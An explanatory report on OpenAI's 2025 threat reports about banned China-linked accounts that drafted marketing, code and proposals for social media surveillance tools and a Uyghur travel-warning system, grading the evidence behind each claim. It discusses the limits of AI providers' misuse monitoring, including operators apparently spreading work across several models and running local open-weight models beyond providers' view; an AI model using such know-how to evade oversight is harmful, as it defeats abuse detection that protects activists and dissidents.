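# OpenAI's 2025 threat reports on China-linked accounts and surveillance tools

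## What are OpenAI's threat reports, and what can the company see?

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, periodically publishes threat reports that describe users it has banned for malicious use and what they did. Two reports from 2025 cover banned accounts, likely run from China, whose operators were working on tools to monitor social media and track people. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, published on 21 February 2025, describes a group of accounts that OpenAI named "Peer Review". Its operators wrote sales material and debugged code for a tool that, by their own account, sent reports on protests in the West to the Chinese security services. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, published on 7 October 2025, describes one user who was promoting a social media "probe" and another who was drafting a proposal to flag the travel of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people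 from Xinjiang in northwestern China.

The cases have earlier dates on OpenAI's website. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), a web copy of the February case, is dated 1 February, and the copies of the October cases are dated 1 October. But Metz (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool* that OpenAI made its announcement "on Friday", which was 21 February.

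### The series and its layout

OpenAI began its series of threat reports in February 2024. By October 2025, it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025), the web announcement of that month's report. Most of the cases concern scams, hacking and influence operations (coordinated efforts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them). The June 2025 report, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025), came between the two reports on monitoring tools and covered ten cases, four of them likely of Chinese origin. The most recent report on China in the series is *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026).

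Most case write-ups have four parts. Under "Actor", investigators state whom they banned and where the activity likely originated. "Behavior" covers how the people worked: their hours, their language and the tasks they brought to the model. "Completions" covers what the model produced for them. Under "Impact", investigators estimate the effect outside ChatGPT. For influence operations, they can often count views and likes, and they grade an operation's reach from 1 to 6 on a published scale. They had no such figures for Peer Review, and OpenAI wrote that assessing its impact would require information from others, including whoever operates the open-source models involved.

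The October cases on China don't follow this layout. OpenAI grouped them in one short section, drawn from "a selection of our disruptions", and gave each user a paragraph or less. The section doesn't separately describe the working hours or prompting habits of the user behind the probe or the user behind the Uyghur proposal. Readers therefore have less evidence for checking the attribution, meaning the judgement of who is behind an account and the level of confidence in it.

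The hedging words in both reports are worth taking literally. "Likely" usually goes with an attribution. In October, investigators placed one scam center "highly likely" in Myanmar and another operation "very likely" in Nigeria, so a plain "likely" suggests moderate confidence. "Appeared" marks an inference about purpose. When investigators write that code appeared intended to run a monitoring tool, they have read the code but have not seen the tool at work. "Cannot independently verify" means that the user is the only source. In the June 2025 report, one user stated in a prompt that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, and OpenAI added that it had no independent evidence for this.

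### What OpenAI can and cannot see

Everything a user types or uploads to ChatGPT passes through OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (August 2026 version) lists prompts, files and images among the data the company collects, along with account and payment details, internet address, time of each request, time zone and device type. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, the company searches this material for misuse using classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models and blocklists, and staff may review what these systems flag. Both documents postdate the 2025 bans, but the evidence in the Peer Review case is of the same kinds. The operators prompted in Chinese and kept mainland Chinese business hours. The volume and variety of their requests were consistent with people typing by hand rather than a script,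 and investigators believed that several people may have shared one account.

Location is harder to establish because a user can hide it with a virtual private network (VPN). A VPN routes traffic through a computer elsewhere, so websites receive that computer's address instead of the user's. Investigators can sometimes recognize signs of VPN use. OpenAI said the user behind the probe was "possibly" using a VPN to connect from China.

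OpenAI argues that an AI company can see parts of this activity that other companies usually can't. An email provider may see that someone opened an account, and a social media platform may see a finished post. The AI company can see the work done between those two steps, including material the author never meant to publish. According to Metz's article in The New York Times, for example, researchers identified the Peer Review campaign because someone working on its tool used OpenAI's technology to debug the code.

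OpenAI cannot see what users do with an answer after they copy it out of ChatGPT. It could read the code that the Peer Review operator pasted into ChatGPT, but said it had no visibility into "whether, how or where" anyone had deployed it. It also cannot see what users do with other companies' models. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, gave an example in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), the transcript of a public conversation held when the October report came out. OpenAI banned an influence operation in mid-2024, and the operation's social media accounts went silent for about ten weeks. Then they started posting again, with text that OpenAI's models had not written. Some months later Anthropic, a rival AI company, reported that it had caught and banned the same operation. Nimmo did not know where the operators had gone after that.

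OpenAI also can't see the client. If a user writes that a tool is for a government agency, OpenAI doesn't see a contract that would confirm it. Nimmo said OpenAI could see someone drawing up the Uyghur proposal but had no evidence on whether anyone ever built or used the system.

These limits affect monitoring tools more than influence operations. Propaganda has to appear in public, so investigators can compare what a model wrote with what later appeared online. In another case from February 2025, likely of Chinese origin, accounts used ChatGPT to write Spanish-language articles critical of the United States. OpenAI found the articles on Latin American news sites, often published the same day the accounts generated them. A monitoring tool only reads material, and if it works, it leaves little for an outsider to find, so the paperwork and code may be the only evidence an AI company ever gets.

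### The "gray zone"

Banned users often make ordinary requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. OpenAI uses the term "gray zone" for such requests, which could be innocent or abusive depending on their context. Refusing them all would also block legitimate uses of ChatGPT, so the company looks at patterns of behavior rather than single exchanges.

In the Peer Review cluster of accounts, investigators found requests for help with code that collects and sorts social media posts, which a marketing firm might well make, and for translation of protest announcements, which a student might make. They also found requests for comments about Chinese dissident organizations and for help proofreading claims that the tool's findings had gone to Chinese embassies. The combination made the activity look like surveillance, so the finding depends on investigators' judgement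 about which accounts belong together. They based that judgement on chat records that outsiders cannot inspect.

### The rules the accounts broke

OpenAI cited different rules in the two reports. In February it pointed to its ban on using AI for "communications surveillance, or unauthorized monitoring of individuals", including on behalf of governments that seek to suppress personal freedoms. In October it wrote that the accounts linked to Chinese government entities had violated its policies on national security uses.

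OpenAI has since reworded its rules. The version of its *Usage policies* that took effect on 29 October 2025, three weeks after the second report, required users to get approval for "national security or intelligence purposes". The current version, effective 20 November 2026, also requires approval for law enforcement purposes, which matters here because the users in several of these cases wrote as if for police or security clients. Security work therefore violates the current policy if the user lacks approval. Approved partners may do such work, though OpenAI states in its principles for national security partnerships that it will not support mass domestic surveillance.

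The current policy no longer includes the phrase "communications surveillance". Users may not compromise other people's privacy, for example by monitoring or profiling their "private or sensitive information" without authorization. They also may not classify individuals by their social behavior or personal traits, or predict from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. The older phrase covers a tool that only collects public posts more clearly than the current privacy rule does. Anyone building such a tool for a police force would still need OpenAI's approval.

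Using ChatGPT from mainland China breaks OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* includes Taiwan but neither mainland China nor Hong Kong, and anyone who connects from a place outside the list risks losing their account. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* extends the restriction to payment methods from those places. The company tightened enforcement in 2024. heise online's *OpenAI warns Chinese* reported its announcement that from 9 July it would block unsupported access to its API, which lets other software call its models. People in China who want to use ChatGPT have a reason to use a VPN whatever their purpose, so VPN use alone is weak evidence of malicious intent.

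### How a social media listening tool works

A social media listening tool is software that collects public posts, sorts them by topic or author, and reports the results to a client. Companies buy such tools to learn what customers think of a product. The software gathers posts through an interface the platform offers or by scraping, which means copying pages automatically. It discards duplicates and keeps posts that match keywords or come from accounts of interest. It then labels each post, for example by subject or by whether the tone is hostile, and gives the client charts, alerts and written summaries.

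Older tools labeled posts with keyword lists and classifiers that engineers had to train for each language and subject. These cope badly with slang, irony and deliberate misspelling, and someone still has to translate the interesting posts and write the briefing. A language model can do much of this work. The developer writes an instruction in plain words, such as "decide whether this post invites people to a demonstration and, if so, extract the city and date." The software sends the instruction to the model with each post and stores the answers in a database. The model can then summarize the day's entries in Chinese. It will make mistakes, and it doesn't help with obtaining the posts, which is difficult because platforms limit automated collection. But it lets a small team cover more languages and change its targets by rewriting the instruction.

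A surveillance tool can use a model that isn't OpenAI's. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where its maker can't see how it is used. The files consist mainly of weights, the numbers that are set during training and used to compute each answer. The model that appeared most often in the Peer Review code was llama3.1:8b, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with about eight billion weights. It ran through Ollama, a free program that downloads such models and lets other software on the same machine send them prompts. Compressed to four bits per weight, the model takes up roughly four gigabytes, which a good desktop computer can handle.

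Once the files are on the machine, prompts don't have to be sent to Meta or anyone else, so Meta has no account to ban and no record of use to examine. OpenAI learned which model the developers had chosen only because one of them pasted the code into ChatGPT for debugging. A ban from ChatGPT could deprive the developers of help with coding and copywriting, but it would not affect any working copy of the tool.

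### Public opinion monitoring in China

Public opinion monitoring (*yuqing*, 舆情) is the Chinese practice, and industry, of tracking online opinion for officials and companies. Contractors sell software that scans for complaints, scandals and calls to protest, and many also write briefings. In February 2024, someone leaked internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai security contractor, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The company's customers included Chinese police and state security agencies, and the files included marketing material for a system to monitor and steer opinion on Twitter.

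In 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of using fake social media accounts to harass dissidents overseas. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) cites that case in describing a later user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. This user asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what they called "cyber special operations". The status reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. Investigators matched some of the claims to public traces, including a fake obituary of a living dissident that Voice of America's Chinese service had reported in 2023. The 2026 report gives a closer view of the customer's side than either 2025 report, but it also comes from OpenAI, so it is not an independent check on the earlier findings.

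Contractors that sell to government offices have to describe their products and propose projects, and their staff have to report on their year's work. The requests in OpenAI's cases fit that routine. One Peer Review account generated what appeared to be an end-of-year performance review, and the influence operation in which a user claimed to work for the Propaganda Department also used ChatGPT for a performance review. Nimmo guessed that the Uyghur proposal came from someone who had a pitch to write, was perhaps in a hurry or unsure of their prose, and used ChatGPT for the document but intended to run the system on a different model.

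## What did the "Peer Review" accounts do with ChatGPT?

The operators of the Peer Review accounts used ChatGPT to look up public figures, translate documents, write political comments and work on a social media listening tool, which they called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant" (千阅境外舆情AI助手). They used ChatGPT to write descriptions of the tool and help debug its code, but OpenAI saw no evidence that the tool ran on OpenAI's models.

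### How OpenAI found and named the case

OpenAI discovered the case through an operator's debugging requests. Nimmo told Metz that it was the first time the company had uncovered an AI-powered surveillance tool of this kind. His claim covers only OpenAI's own cases, which the company had been publishing for only a year. Chinese contractors, including i-Soon, had already marketed software for monitoring Western platforms.

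OpenAI named the network "Peer Review" because it was "promoting and reviewing surveillance tooling". "Promoting" refers to the sales text, and "reviewing" presumably refers to the work on the code.

OpenAI described the accounts only as a "set" or "cluster". It did not disclose how many accounts it had banned or over what period, as Reuters noted in a story Nukta ran as *OpenAI removes users in China, North Korea suspected of malicious activities*. The model that appeared most often in the code was a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, so at least some of the debugging took place in the seven months before OpenAI published the case.

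### Why OpenAI thought the operators were in China

OpenAI judged that the accounts "likely originated in China" based on "behavioral patterns and other findings", but didn't say what the other findings were. The patterns that bear on location are the prompts in Chinese and the activity during mainland business hours. Both fit an office in mainland China but don't prove it, since Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore share its time zone and also have many Chinese speakers.

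The tool's name is a further hint of a link to mainland China. OpenAI printed it in simplified characters, which are standard there, whereas Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use traditional ones. OpenAI didn't cite this as evidence, but in a later case it treated simplified characters as a sign that people posing as a Hong Kong consulting firm were actually on the mainland.

The regular hours and the signs of manual typing and a shared account suggest that the operators were a small team doing a job. Manual typing and account sharing don't indicate where the team was located. OpenAI did not name a company or government agency as the team's employer.

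### Research, translation and comments

OpenAI sorted the operators' activity into four kinds of work, and three of them did not directly involve the Qianyue assistant.

The operators used ChatGPT for basic research, as people had earlier used search engines. They looked for public information about think tanks in the United States, and about politicians and government officials in countries including Australia, Cambodia and the United States. OpenAI didn't publish the names. A student or journalist might make the same requests, so it's hard to infer the operators' purpose from these requests alone.

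They also uploaded screenshots of English-language documents and asked ChatGPT to read, translate and analyze them. Some showed announcements of Uyghur rights protests in various Western cities, which OpenAI thought the operators might have copied from social media. The rest seemed to deal with diplomacy and government in the Indo-Pacific. OpenAI had too little evidence to tell whether the documents were authentic or how the operators had obtained them.

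The operators also used ChatGPT to write short and medium-length comments, some about Chinese dissident organizations, notably Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, and others about US policies and politics. They occasionally told ChatGPT to write as an English speaker called "Thompson". Influence operations often invent commenters like this, but OpenAI searched for the comments online and found none. Peer Review is separate from "Sponsored Discontent", the influence operation behind the Spanish-language articles described in the same report. Sponsored Discontent's operators did post comments on X attacking a Chinese dissident.

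Comments were a small part of what the Peer Review accounts produced. OpenAI judged that very little of the activity was meant for publication. Much more was for building capabilities, such as debugging code, or for internal purposes, such as analyzing images and preparing promotional material. This is why OpenAI listed the case under "Surveillance" rather than with influence operations.

### The Qianyue assistant as its makers described it

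Fourth, the accounts worked on the Qianyue assistant itself. Its Chinese name contains *yuqing*, the public opinion monitoring industry's own term. It also contains *jingwai* (境外), which literally means "outside the border" and which OpenAI translated as "overseas". *Qianyue* (千阅) means roughly "a thousand readings".

The operators had ChatGPT write detailed descriptions of the tool that read like sales pitches. According to these descriptions, the tool collected and analyzed posts and comments from platforms such as X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit. China blocks all six, so the tool would mostly collect posts from people who are outside the country or use a VPN.

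Ohlberg (2026) explains in *Outsourcing Influence* that Chinese departments want to monitor Western platforms because a scandal that embarrasses them can start abroad, where Chinese citizens and the diaspora also post. Even officials with no role in foreign affairs, including those in small cities with little international exposure, now ask their contractors for this monitoring.

According to its descriptions, one purpose of the Qianyue assistant was to find conversations about Chinese political and social topics, especially calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. It would then pass what it found to the Chinese authorities. Since OpenAI called this "one purpose", the descriptions may have listed others that OpenAI didn't publish.

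The operators also claimed that the system had already delivered results. They asked ChatGPT to proofread statements that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents who were watching protests in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. This is a stronger claim than the one about the tool's purpose because it describes something that had supposedly happened. ChatGPT is also less likely to have invented it, since the claim was already in the text it was asked to proofread. A chatbot writing a product description from a short request may add plausible features that the user never mentioned.

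OpenAI had the text of what appeared to be marketing material but could not verify the software it described, according to *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool*, a Bloomberg report published in The Star. On a press call the day before OpenAI released its report, Nimmo called the case a "troubling glimpse" of how a non-democratic actor tried to use American AI, but added "according to the materials they were generating themselves". OpenAI's October report was also cautious, describing Peer Review as a case "aimed at designing" a listening tool that the operators "claimed was for the Chinese security forces".

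### The code and the models it named

The operator of a separate account in the same cluster used ChatGPT to edit and debug code that appeared designed to run the monitoring tool, so the cluster's work went beyond sales text. OpenAI didn't publish the code, say how complete it was, or say whether the bugs were fixed.

The model named most often in the code for the tool's "analysis and generation" was Meta's llama3.1:8b, run through Ollama. In a listening tool, that work would mean sorting the posts and writing summaries for the client. The developers could run this model themselves, and they used ChatGPT to help write the program that would send posts to it.

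The same account mentioned two Chinese models, Alibaba Cloud's Qwen and an unspecified DeepSeek model. These mentions are weaker evidence about the Qianyue assistant than the references to Llama, because OpenAI reported them alongside other code the operator was debugging, apparently for analyzing malware, and did not state that either Chinese model powered the assistant. Malware analysis is also ambiguous, since security companies do it to protect their customers and attackers may do it to learn from other people's tools.

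Nimmo did not know why the operators had used or mentioned so many models. "Maybe they wanted to break up their signal," he said, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025). He meant that when people spread their work across several models, each provider sees only part of it. He added that there could be many other reasons. Developers often try several models to compare cost and quality, and a tool that processes large numbers of posts is cheaper to run on a free local model than on a paid service.

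The apparent performance review also came from this account. In it, the operator claimed to have produced phishing emails for unspecified clients in China. Phishing emails trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. OpenAI saw no evidence or claim that the operator had used AI for the emails. The review suggests that at least one person who worked on the monitoring tool also did offensive hacking, and the word "clients" fits a contractor better than a government employee. But people have reasons to exaggerate in performance reviews, and OpenAI reported no phishing emails that would support the claim.

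### Following one protest notice through the tool

This invented example shows which parts of the system OpenAI had evidence for. Suppose an activist in Germany posts this notice on Facebook: "Stand with the Uyghurs. Rally outside the Chinese consulate in Munich, Saturday, 2 pm." If the Qianyue assistant worked as its makers described, the notice would go through the steps below.

| Step | What would happen to the notice | What OpenAI saw |
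|---|---|---|
| Collection | The tool copies the post from Facebook, along with the comments under it. | A sales claim that the tool took in Facebook posts and comments. OpenAI also saw code apparently meant to run the tool, but its write-up doesn't describe the collecting part. |
| Analysis | A language model reads the post and marks it as a call to attend a demonstration about human rights in China. | A sales claim, and code that most often named llama3.1:8b for the analysis. |
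| Writing | The model produces a short entry for a report: "Uyghur rally, Munich, Saturday, 2 pm." | A sales claim that the tool supplied reports, and code that most often named the same model for generating text. OpenAI described no finished report. |
| Delivery | The report goes to a Chinese embassy or to an intelligence agent who monitors protests in Germany. | A sales claim that such deliveries had taken place. OpenAI described no message and named no recipient. |
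| Use | The recipient acts on the report, for example by sending someone to photograph the crowd. | Nothing. |

The evidence is strongest for analysis and writing, in the middle of the table, where OpenAI could compare the operators' claims with code that appeared designed to do what they described. But OpenAI saw only the code. A developer can debug such code with a few made-up posts, and OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had ever connected it to Facebook or run it on real notices.

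The later steps would matter most to the activist in Munich, but OpenAI had only the operators' claims about them, or no evidence. Such a report could reach an embassy by email or on paper without passing through ChatGPT.

OpenAI also saw operators upload screenshots of announcements of Uyghur rights protests and ask ChatGPT to translate them, which required no listening tool. In those cases ChatGPT itself processed the notices, one at a time and at a person's request. OpenAI didn't say whether the screenshots were connected to the Qianyue assistant. The operators may have been collecting examples for the tool, or they may have been doing by hand what they advertised as automatic.

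## What did the accounts in the October 2025 report ask for?

The users in the October 2025 report mostly asked ChatGPT for documents and information. One wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe". Another wanted a proposal for a system to give early warning of travel by people classed as "Uyghur-related" and high-risk. Three more asked about an X account that criticized the Chinese government, a petition in Mongolia and the day's news.

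### Separate users with different links to government

Peer Review was a cluster of accounts that OpenAI tied to one tool, but OpenAI gave the October cases no operation name and reported no connection between the users. There were probably other cases, since OpenAI introduced most of these with "for example". For instance, it mentioned tools for analyzing data from both Chinese and Western social media, but neither of the tools it described was aimed at a platform that operates in mainland China.

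OpenAI judged the activity to be "individual rather than institutional", meaning that it saw individual users, not a government agency adopting its models on a large scale. Those users could still have been working for an employer. The description would fit a police officer who used ChatGPT on their own initiative to draft an official proposal, or a contractor's employee using it to meet a deadline.

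OpenAI described each user's link to government differently. It called the user who wrote the Uyghur proposal "likely connected to a government entity". It didn't individually assess whether the user behind the probe had such a connection. It wrote only that the tool was "purportedly" for a government client, but it placed the case in a section on people "apparently linked" to Chinese government entities. It said the three users who asked for research "appeared to be linked" to such entities. OpenAI didn't name an entity in any of these cases or explain how it reached its view.

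In *Suspected Chinese government operatives used ChatGPT to shape mass surveillance proposals*, a CNN report from October 2025, Lyngaas and Sciutto attributed both the probe and the Uyghur proposal to "suspected Chinese government operatives". But the user behind the probe may equally have been a salesperson at a private company.

### The social media probe

According to OpenAI, the user behind the probe wanted help with marketing and project plans for a social media listening tool. The user called it a *tanzhen* (探针), or "probe", which Chinese engineers commonly use to mean a sensor or small program that feeds data to a monitoring system. It could allegedly scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube. The sales text for February's Qianyue assistant listed the same platforms, but with Telegram instead of TikTok. TikTok, like the other five, is unavailable in mainland China, so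 the probe, like the assistant, would mostly have picked up posts by people abroad.

The probe was meant to find what the user described as extremist speech, along with ethnic, religious and political content. OpenAI didn't publish the user's definition of extremism, but Chinese law uses the term very broadly. According to *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a 2019 study by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, the legal definitions can cover wearing an "abnormal" beard or giving a baby a name that "exaggerates religious fervor". The other three categories don't require a post to be extreme. Taken literally, "religious content" would include a notice about Friday prayers, and "political content" would include most discussion of any government.

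The user didn't ask ChatGPT to scan or sort any posts, and OpenAI could not verify that a Chinese government entity had used the probe. OpenAI described only promotional materials and plans for the probe, which a company may write before it has a product, so they don't show that the probe existed. The evidence was stronger in the Peer Review case, where investigators also saw code that appeared designed to run the tool.

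### The Uyghur inflow warning model

The other proposal was for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model" (高危涉维吾尔关注人员流入预警模型). The system would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk.

OpenAI didn't explain how the comparison would work, but China's national ID numbers would make it fairly simple. Suppose a woman from Kashgar, in southern Xinjiang, books a train to the eastern city of Jinan for Friday. Her booking includes her ID number, which the system looks up in police records. It finds that she is marked as high-risk and alerts the Jinan police on Wednesday. The term "inflow" (流入), which refers to people arriving in a place, suggests this kind of use. If so, the customer would probably be an office at the destination, which could be anywhere in China.

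None of these steps needs a language model. A conventional database can match two lists of ID numbers, and "model" in the system's name may just mean a set of rules that trigger a warning. OpenAI could not confirm what technology the user had in mind.

OpenAI noted that the proposal left "Uyghur-related and high-risk" undefined, which makes it unclear how someone would get onto the list. "Uyghur-related" could extend to a Han Chinese spouse, an employer or a traveling companion. "High-risk" could mean someone convicted of violence or someone who had phoned a sister abroad. The police would decide whom the terms covered, and the system would apply their decision to every booking.

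The user asked only for a general proposal, not for help building the system. OpenAI didn't say how much of the proposal came from the user and how much from ChatGPT. The idea of matching bookings with police records is some evidence of what the user or their office wanted if the user supplied it, but much weaker evidence if ChatGPT suggested it in response to a vague request. The Chinese name is better evidence of the user's intentions, because OpenAI attributes it to the user.

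### How the proposal compares with known police systems

Chinese police had sought systems with most of these features years before ChatGPT was released. The closest match is the "Police Cloud", a national project to combine police files with data from other government departments and private companies. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2017) draws on tender documents that police in Shandong, Jiangsu and Tianjin published between 2015 and 2017. Police in Weihai, a city in Shandong, wanted to combine 63 types of their own data with 115 types from 43 other departments and industries.

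A tender describes what the police wanted to buy, so it has some of the same weaknesses as a proposal. But Human Rights Watch also found an account in a Chinese legal newspaper of a Shandong system in use. Every morning at eight, the system sent messages to officers' phones about people who had entered their area, based on sources such as hotel registrations and civil aviation data. In September 2015 it alerted officers that a man with a record of drug use had checked into a hotel in Dongying District. They visited him, learned that his sister had been punished for "endangering state security", and placed him under monitoring. The newspaper was presenting the system as a success, but its account still indicates that police acted on this kind of alert a decade before the proposal.

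The better-known comparison is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system in Xinjiang that combines data about residents and sends officials the names of people to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018) first described it from procurement notices and interviews. The group then obtained the app that officials use with the system and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The resulting 2019 study describes in detail the instructions the app gives officials. When people move into or out of the area where they are registered to live, the app can send an officer their recent movements and instructions to find out why they moved, where they are staying and who is with them.

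The following table compares the two systems, as Human Rights Watch and its earlier reports describe them, with the proposal.

| Feature of the proposal | Police Cloud | IJOP |
|---|---|---|
| Uses transport bookings | Plans call for flight and train records | Tracks phones, ID cards and vehicles; a link to flight and train registrations is unconfirmed |
| Compares travelers with police records | Jinan's plan selects arrivals by traits including ethnicity and criminal record | Checkpoints pick out people by ID card, phone or face |
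| Warns of arrivals | Jinan's plan includes daily or weekly updates to officers' handheld devices | Alerts officers when people move into or out of their registered area |
| Singles out Uyghurs | Tianjin's tender names "Uyghurs from South Xinjiang" as a group to monitor | Covers everyone in Xinjiang; most of the app's criteria don't mention ethnicity or religion |

The proposal's Chinese name also contains a term used in the IJOP app, *guanzhu renyuan* (关注人员), roughly "people of concern", which OpenAI's English version leaves out. In the app, the term appears in a category for people linked to "those who are being especially watched". This suggests that the user knew police language, but the term is too general to tie the proposal to the IJOP or to Xinjiang.

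Records from Xinjiang also show that an alert can lead to detention. Human Rights Watch (2020) analyzed a leaked list of more than 2,000 people from Aksu prefecture whom the IJOP had apparently flagged before officials sent them to "political education" camps. To test whether the list was genuine, the group showed it to Uyghurs abroad, who recognized 18 close relatives on it. The reasons for detention included travel to Beijing or Shanghai and trips within Xinjiang to places such as Ürümqi and Kashgar. Officials detained one woman because she had gone to Kashgar once and spent a night in Hotan, both in 2013.

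The app's code is less sophisticated than the official publicity suggests. Much of the system seems to run on simple rules, such as sending an officer to investigate when a car's driver isn't its registered owner. That makes the Uyghur proposal more believable, because a useful version wouldn't need advanced AI. Getting complete and consistent data may be harder. The 2017 study cites Chinese academics who reported that other agencies resisted sharing information with the police and that records from different programs were hard to reconcile.

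Human Rights Watch's researchers had no login for the app, and the central system remained "largely a black box" to them. They didn't know whether the IJOP exchanged data with police systems elsewhere in China. The app allowed officials to report that a missing person "has left Xinjiang", which may mean the systems weren't connected, since a connected system would already have had that information. A procurement document from January 2020 states that the company behind the IJOP built a system of the same name in Yinchuan, outside Xinjiang, but its use there is unclear.

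Other leaks provide some related evidence but don't settle the question. The Intercept (2021) reported on a police database from Ürümqi, which showed that the authorities collected text messages, call records and banking records from Muslim minorities. More recently, the German broadcaster DW described a police dashboard from Zhangjiakou, a city northwest of Beijing. It was a test version but contained real data, including the train carriage and seat numbers of people the police were tracking. This data is similar to the transport data in the Uyghur proposal, although the people tracked were foreigners.

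The proposal is plausible because police had access to travel records, wanted warnings about arrivals and treated Uyghurs as a group to watch. But its resemblance to existing police systems doesn't show that anyone built the proposed one. Someone writing a pitch for a police client would naturally borrow from those systems, and the pitch would look the same whether or not the client bought it.

The October 2025 report attributed the request for help drafting the proposal to one user who was "likely connected" to a Chinese government entity. In June 2026, OpenAI described this less carefully, writing that "Chinese government entities" had asked ChatGPT for the help. OpenAI gave no new evidence for the change, so the 2025 wording is safer.

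### Profiling and research requests

The three remaining users in the October report asked ChatGPT for information. One asked it to identify the funding sources of an X account that criticized the Chinese government, and another asked who had organized a petition in Mongolia. These requests were narrower than the plans for monitoring tools, but a successful answer could have exposed particular people to pressure.

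OpenAI said that in both cases ChatGPT returned only publicly available information, which didn't include the funding sources or the organizers' identities. OpenAI didn't say that the model had refused. It may have declined to look for the names, or it may have looked and found nothing. The difference matters in judging the safeguards, because a model that looked and found nothing might find the names behind a better-documented petition.

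The remaining user asked for a daily summary of breaking news relevant to China, including sensitive topics such as the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and the birthday of the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan Buddhist leader. OpenAI compared some of this activity to an ordinary internet search. A foreign newspaper covering China might want the same summary, but OpenAI considered the activity notable because the user appeared to be linked to the Chinese government.

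Together, the requests fit what Nimmo told CNN about officials who were already carrying out surveillance and had now heard of AI. Lyngaas and Sciutto quoted him as saying the officials were thinking "maybe we can use this to get a little bit better".

### A similar request in 2026

OpenAI described another request for a monitoring system in its report of 10 June 2026. The request came from a cluster of accounts, likely of Chinese origin, that OpenAI named the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign. The accounts mostly produced short comments and political cartoons criticizing the United States, which other accounts, likely fake, then posted on X. Few people engaged with the posts.

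The operators also asked for assessments of the risks to public opinion posed by events including protests, school bullying, crowd movements in Shanghai, incidents involving police, and traffic enforcement. OpenAI considered the language of these requests consistent with people associated with China's public security system, but could not establish which institution the operators belonged to. Police would have reason to follow all these subjects, but so would a contractor that writes public opinion briefings for them, and it would probably use the same terms.

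The same operators asked ChatGPT for a concept for an AI system to monitor public opinion online. The system would automatically collect "harmful" information from the social media accounts of "key persons", keep logs, download videos for large-scale analysis, and send risk notifications. "Key persons" is probably a translation of the police category that Human Rights Watch calls "focus personnel". The Ministry of Public Security's list for that category includes terrorism suspects and wanted persons, but also petitioners (people who complain to the government, often about abuses by officials) and people who "undermine stability".

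These operators asked for more than the accounts in the October report did. The user behind the probe wanted help presenting and planning a tool, whereas these operators asked ChatGPT to propose how a system might work. The model gave a general answer of about 500 words. Its advice on storing and managing data would apply to almost any large archive, and it included no ideas for collecting the data, which is the harder part of the job.

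It's unclear why ChatGPT left out the collection methods. Its safety training may have led it to avoid the subject, or its answer may have been vague because the question was. OpenAI wrote elsewhere in the report that its models "refused" to produce personal attacks on a Chinese dissident, but it didn't use that word about the monitoring system.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have reported a similar request since then. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covered an August case involving a Russian influence campaign. OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026 dealt with Russian and Iranian influence operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Russian operators in that report also used ChatGPT for paperwork, and their main use was writing internal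 reports to an unknown superior.

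## How strong is the evidence, and how did outsiders respond?

The evidence that the users were in China is fairly good. There is less evidence that they worked for the Chinese state or that their tools existed as working software, and almost none that anyone used the tools. Outsiders have added little evidence, because nearly everyone who commented relied on OpenAI's account.

### Grading four claims

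The table grades each claim on the evidence that OpenAI published. Working for the state includes working as a contractor.

| Claim | Qianyue assistant | Probe | Uyghur inflow warning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The users were in China | Fairly strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| They worked for the state | Weak to moderate | Weak | Moderate |
| The tool existed | Moderate for draft code, weak for a finished product | Weak | Very weak |
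| Someone used the tool | Weak | None | None |

The Peer Review operators' language and working hours would also fit Taiwan or Singapore, but their claim to supply Chinese embassies makes mainland China more likely. For the two October tools, OpenAI published almost nothing about location except that one user may have used a VPN, so readers have to trust its judgement.

The October report documents another attribution better. OpenAI banned a cluster of Chinese-language accounts whose operators worked on phishing emails and malware. Someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from the email address behind one of the accounts, and two security companies, Proofpoint and Volexity, had already described the groups involved. OpenAI published no such link for the monitoring tools. But its investigators sometimes hold back from naming a culprit when they could. In the same report, they declined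 to attribute a set of Korean-language accounts to North Korea, although the language, working hours and subject matter all fitted.

A link to the state is plausible but hard to show. Ohlberg writes that thousands of government offices buy monitoring from competing vendors. A central directive in 2016 made offices at every level responsible for responding promptly to public opinion incidents. The buyers now include universities, courts, hospitals and tax bureaus as well as police. So a "government client" need not be a security agency, and a vendor may write a pitch for a client it doesn't have yet. The link is best supported for the user behind the Uyghur proposal, whom OpenAI judged "likely connected to a government entity", but OpenAI gave no reasons for that judgment.

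OpenAI saw code only for the Qianyue assistant, and that code was still being debugged and may never have become a product. For the other two tools it saw only documents, and a proposal doesn't show that a tool was built.

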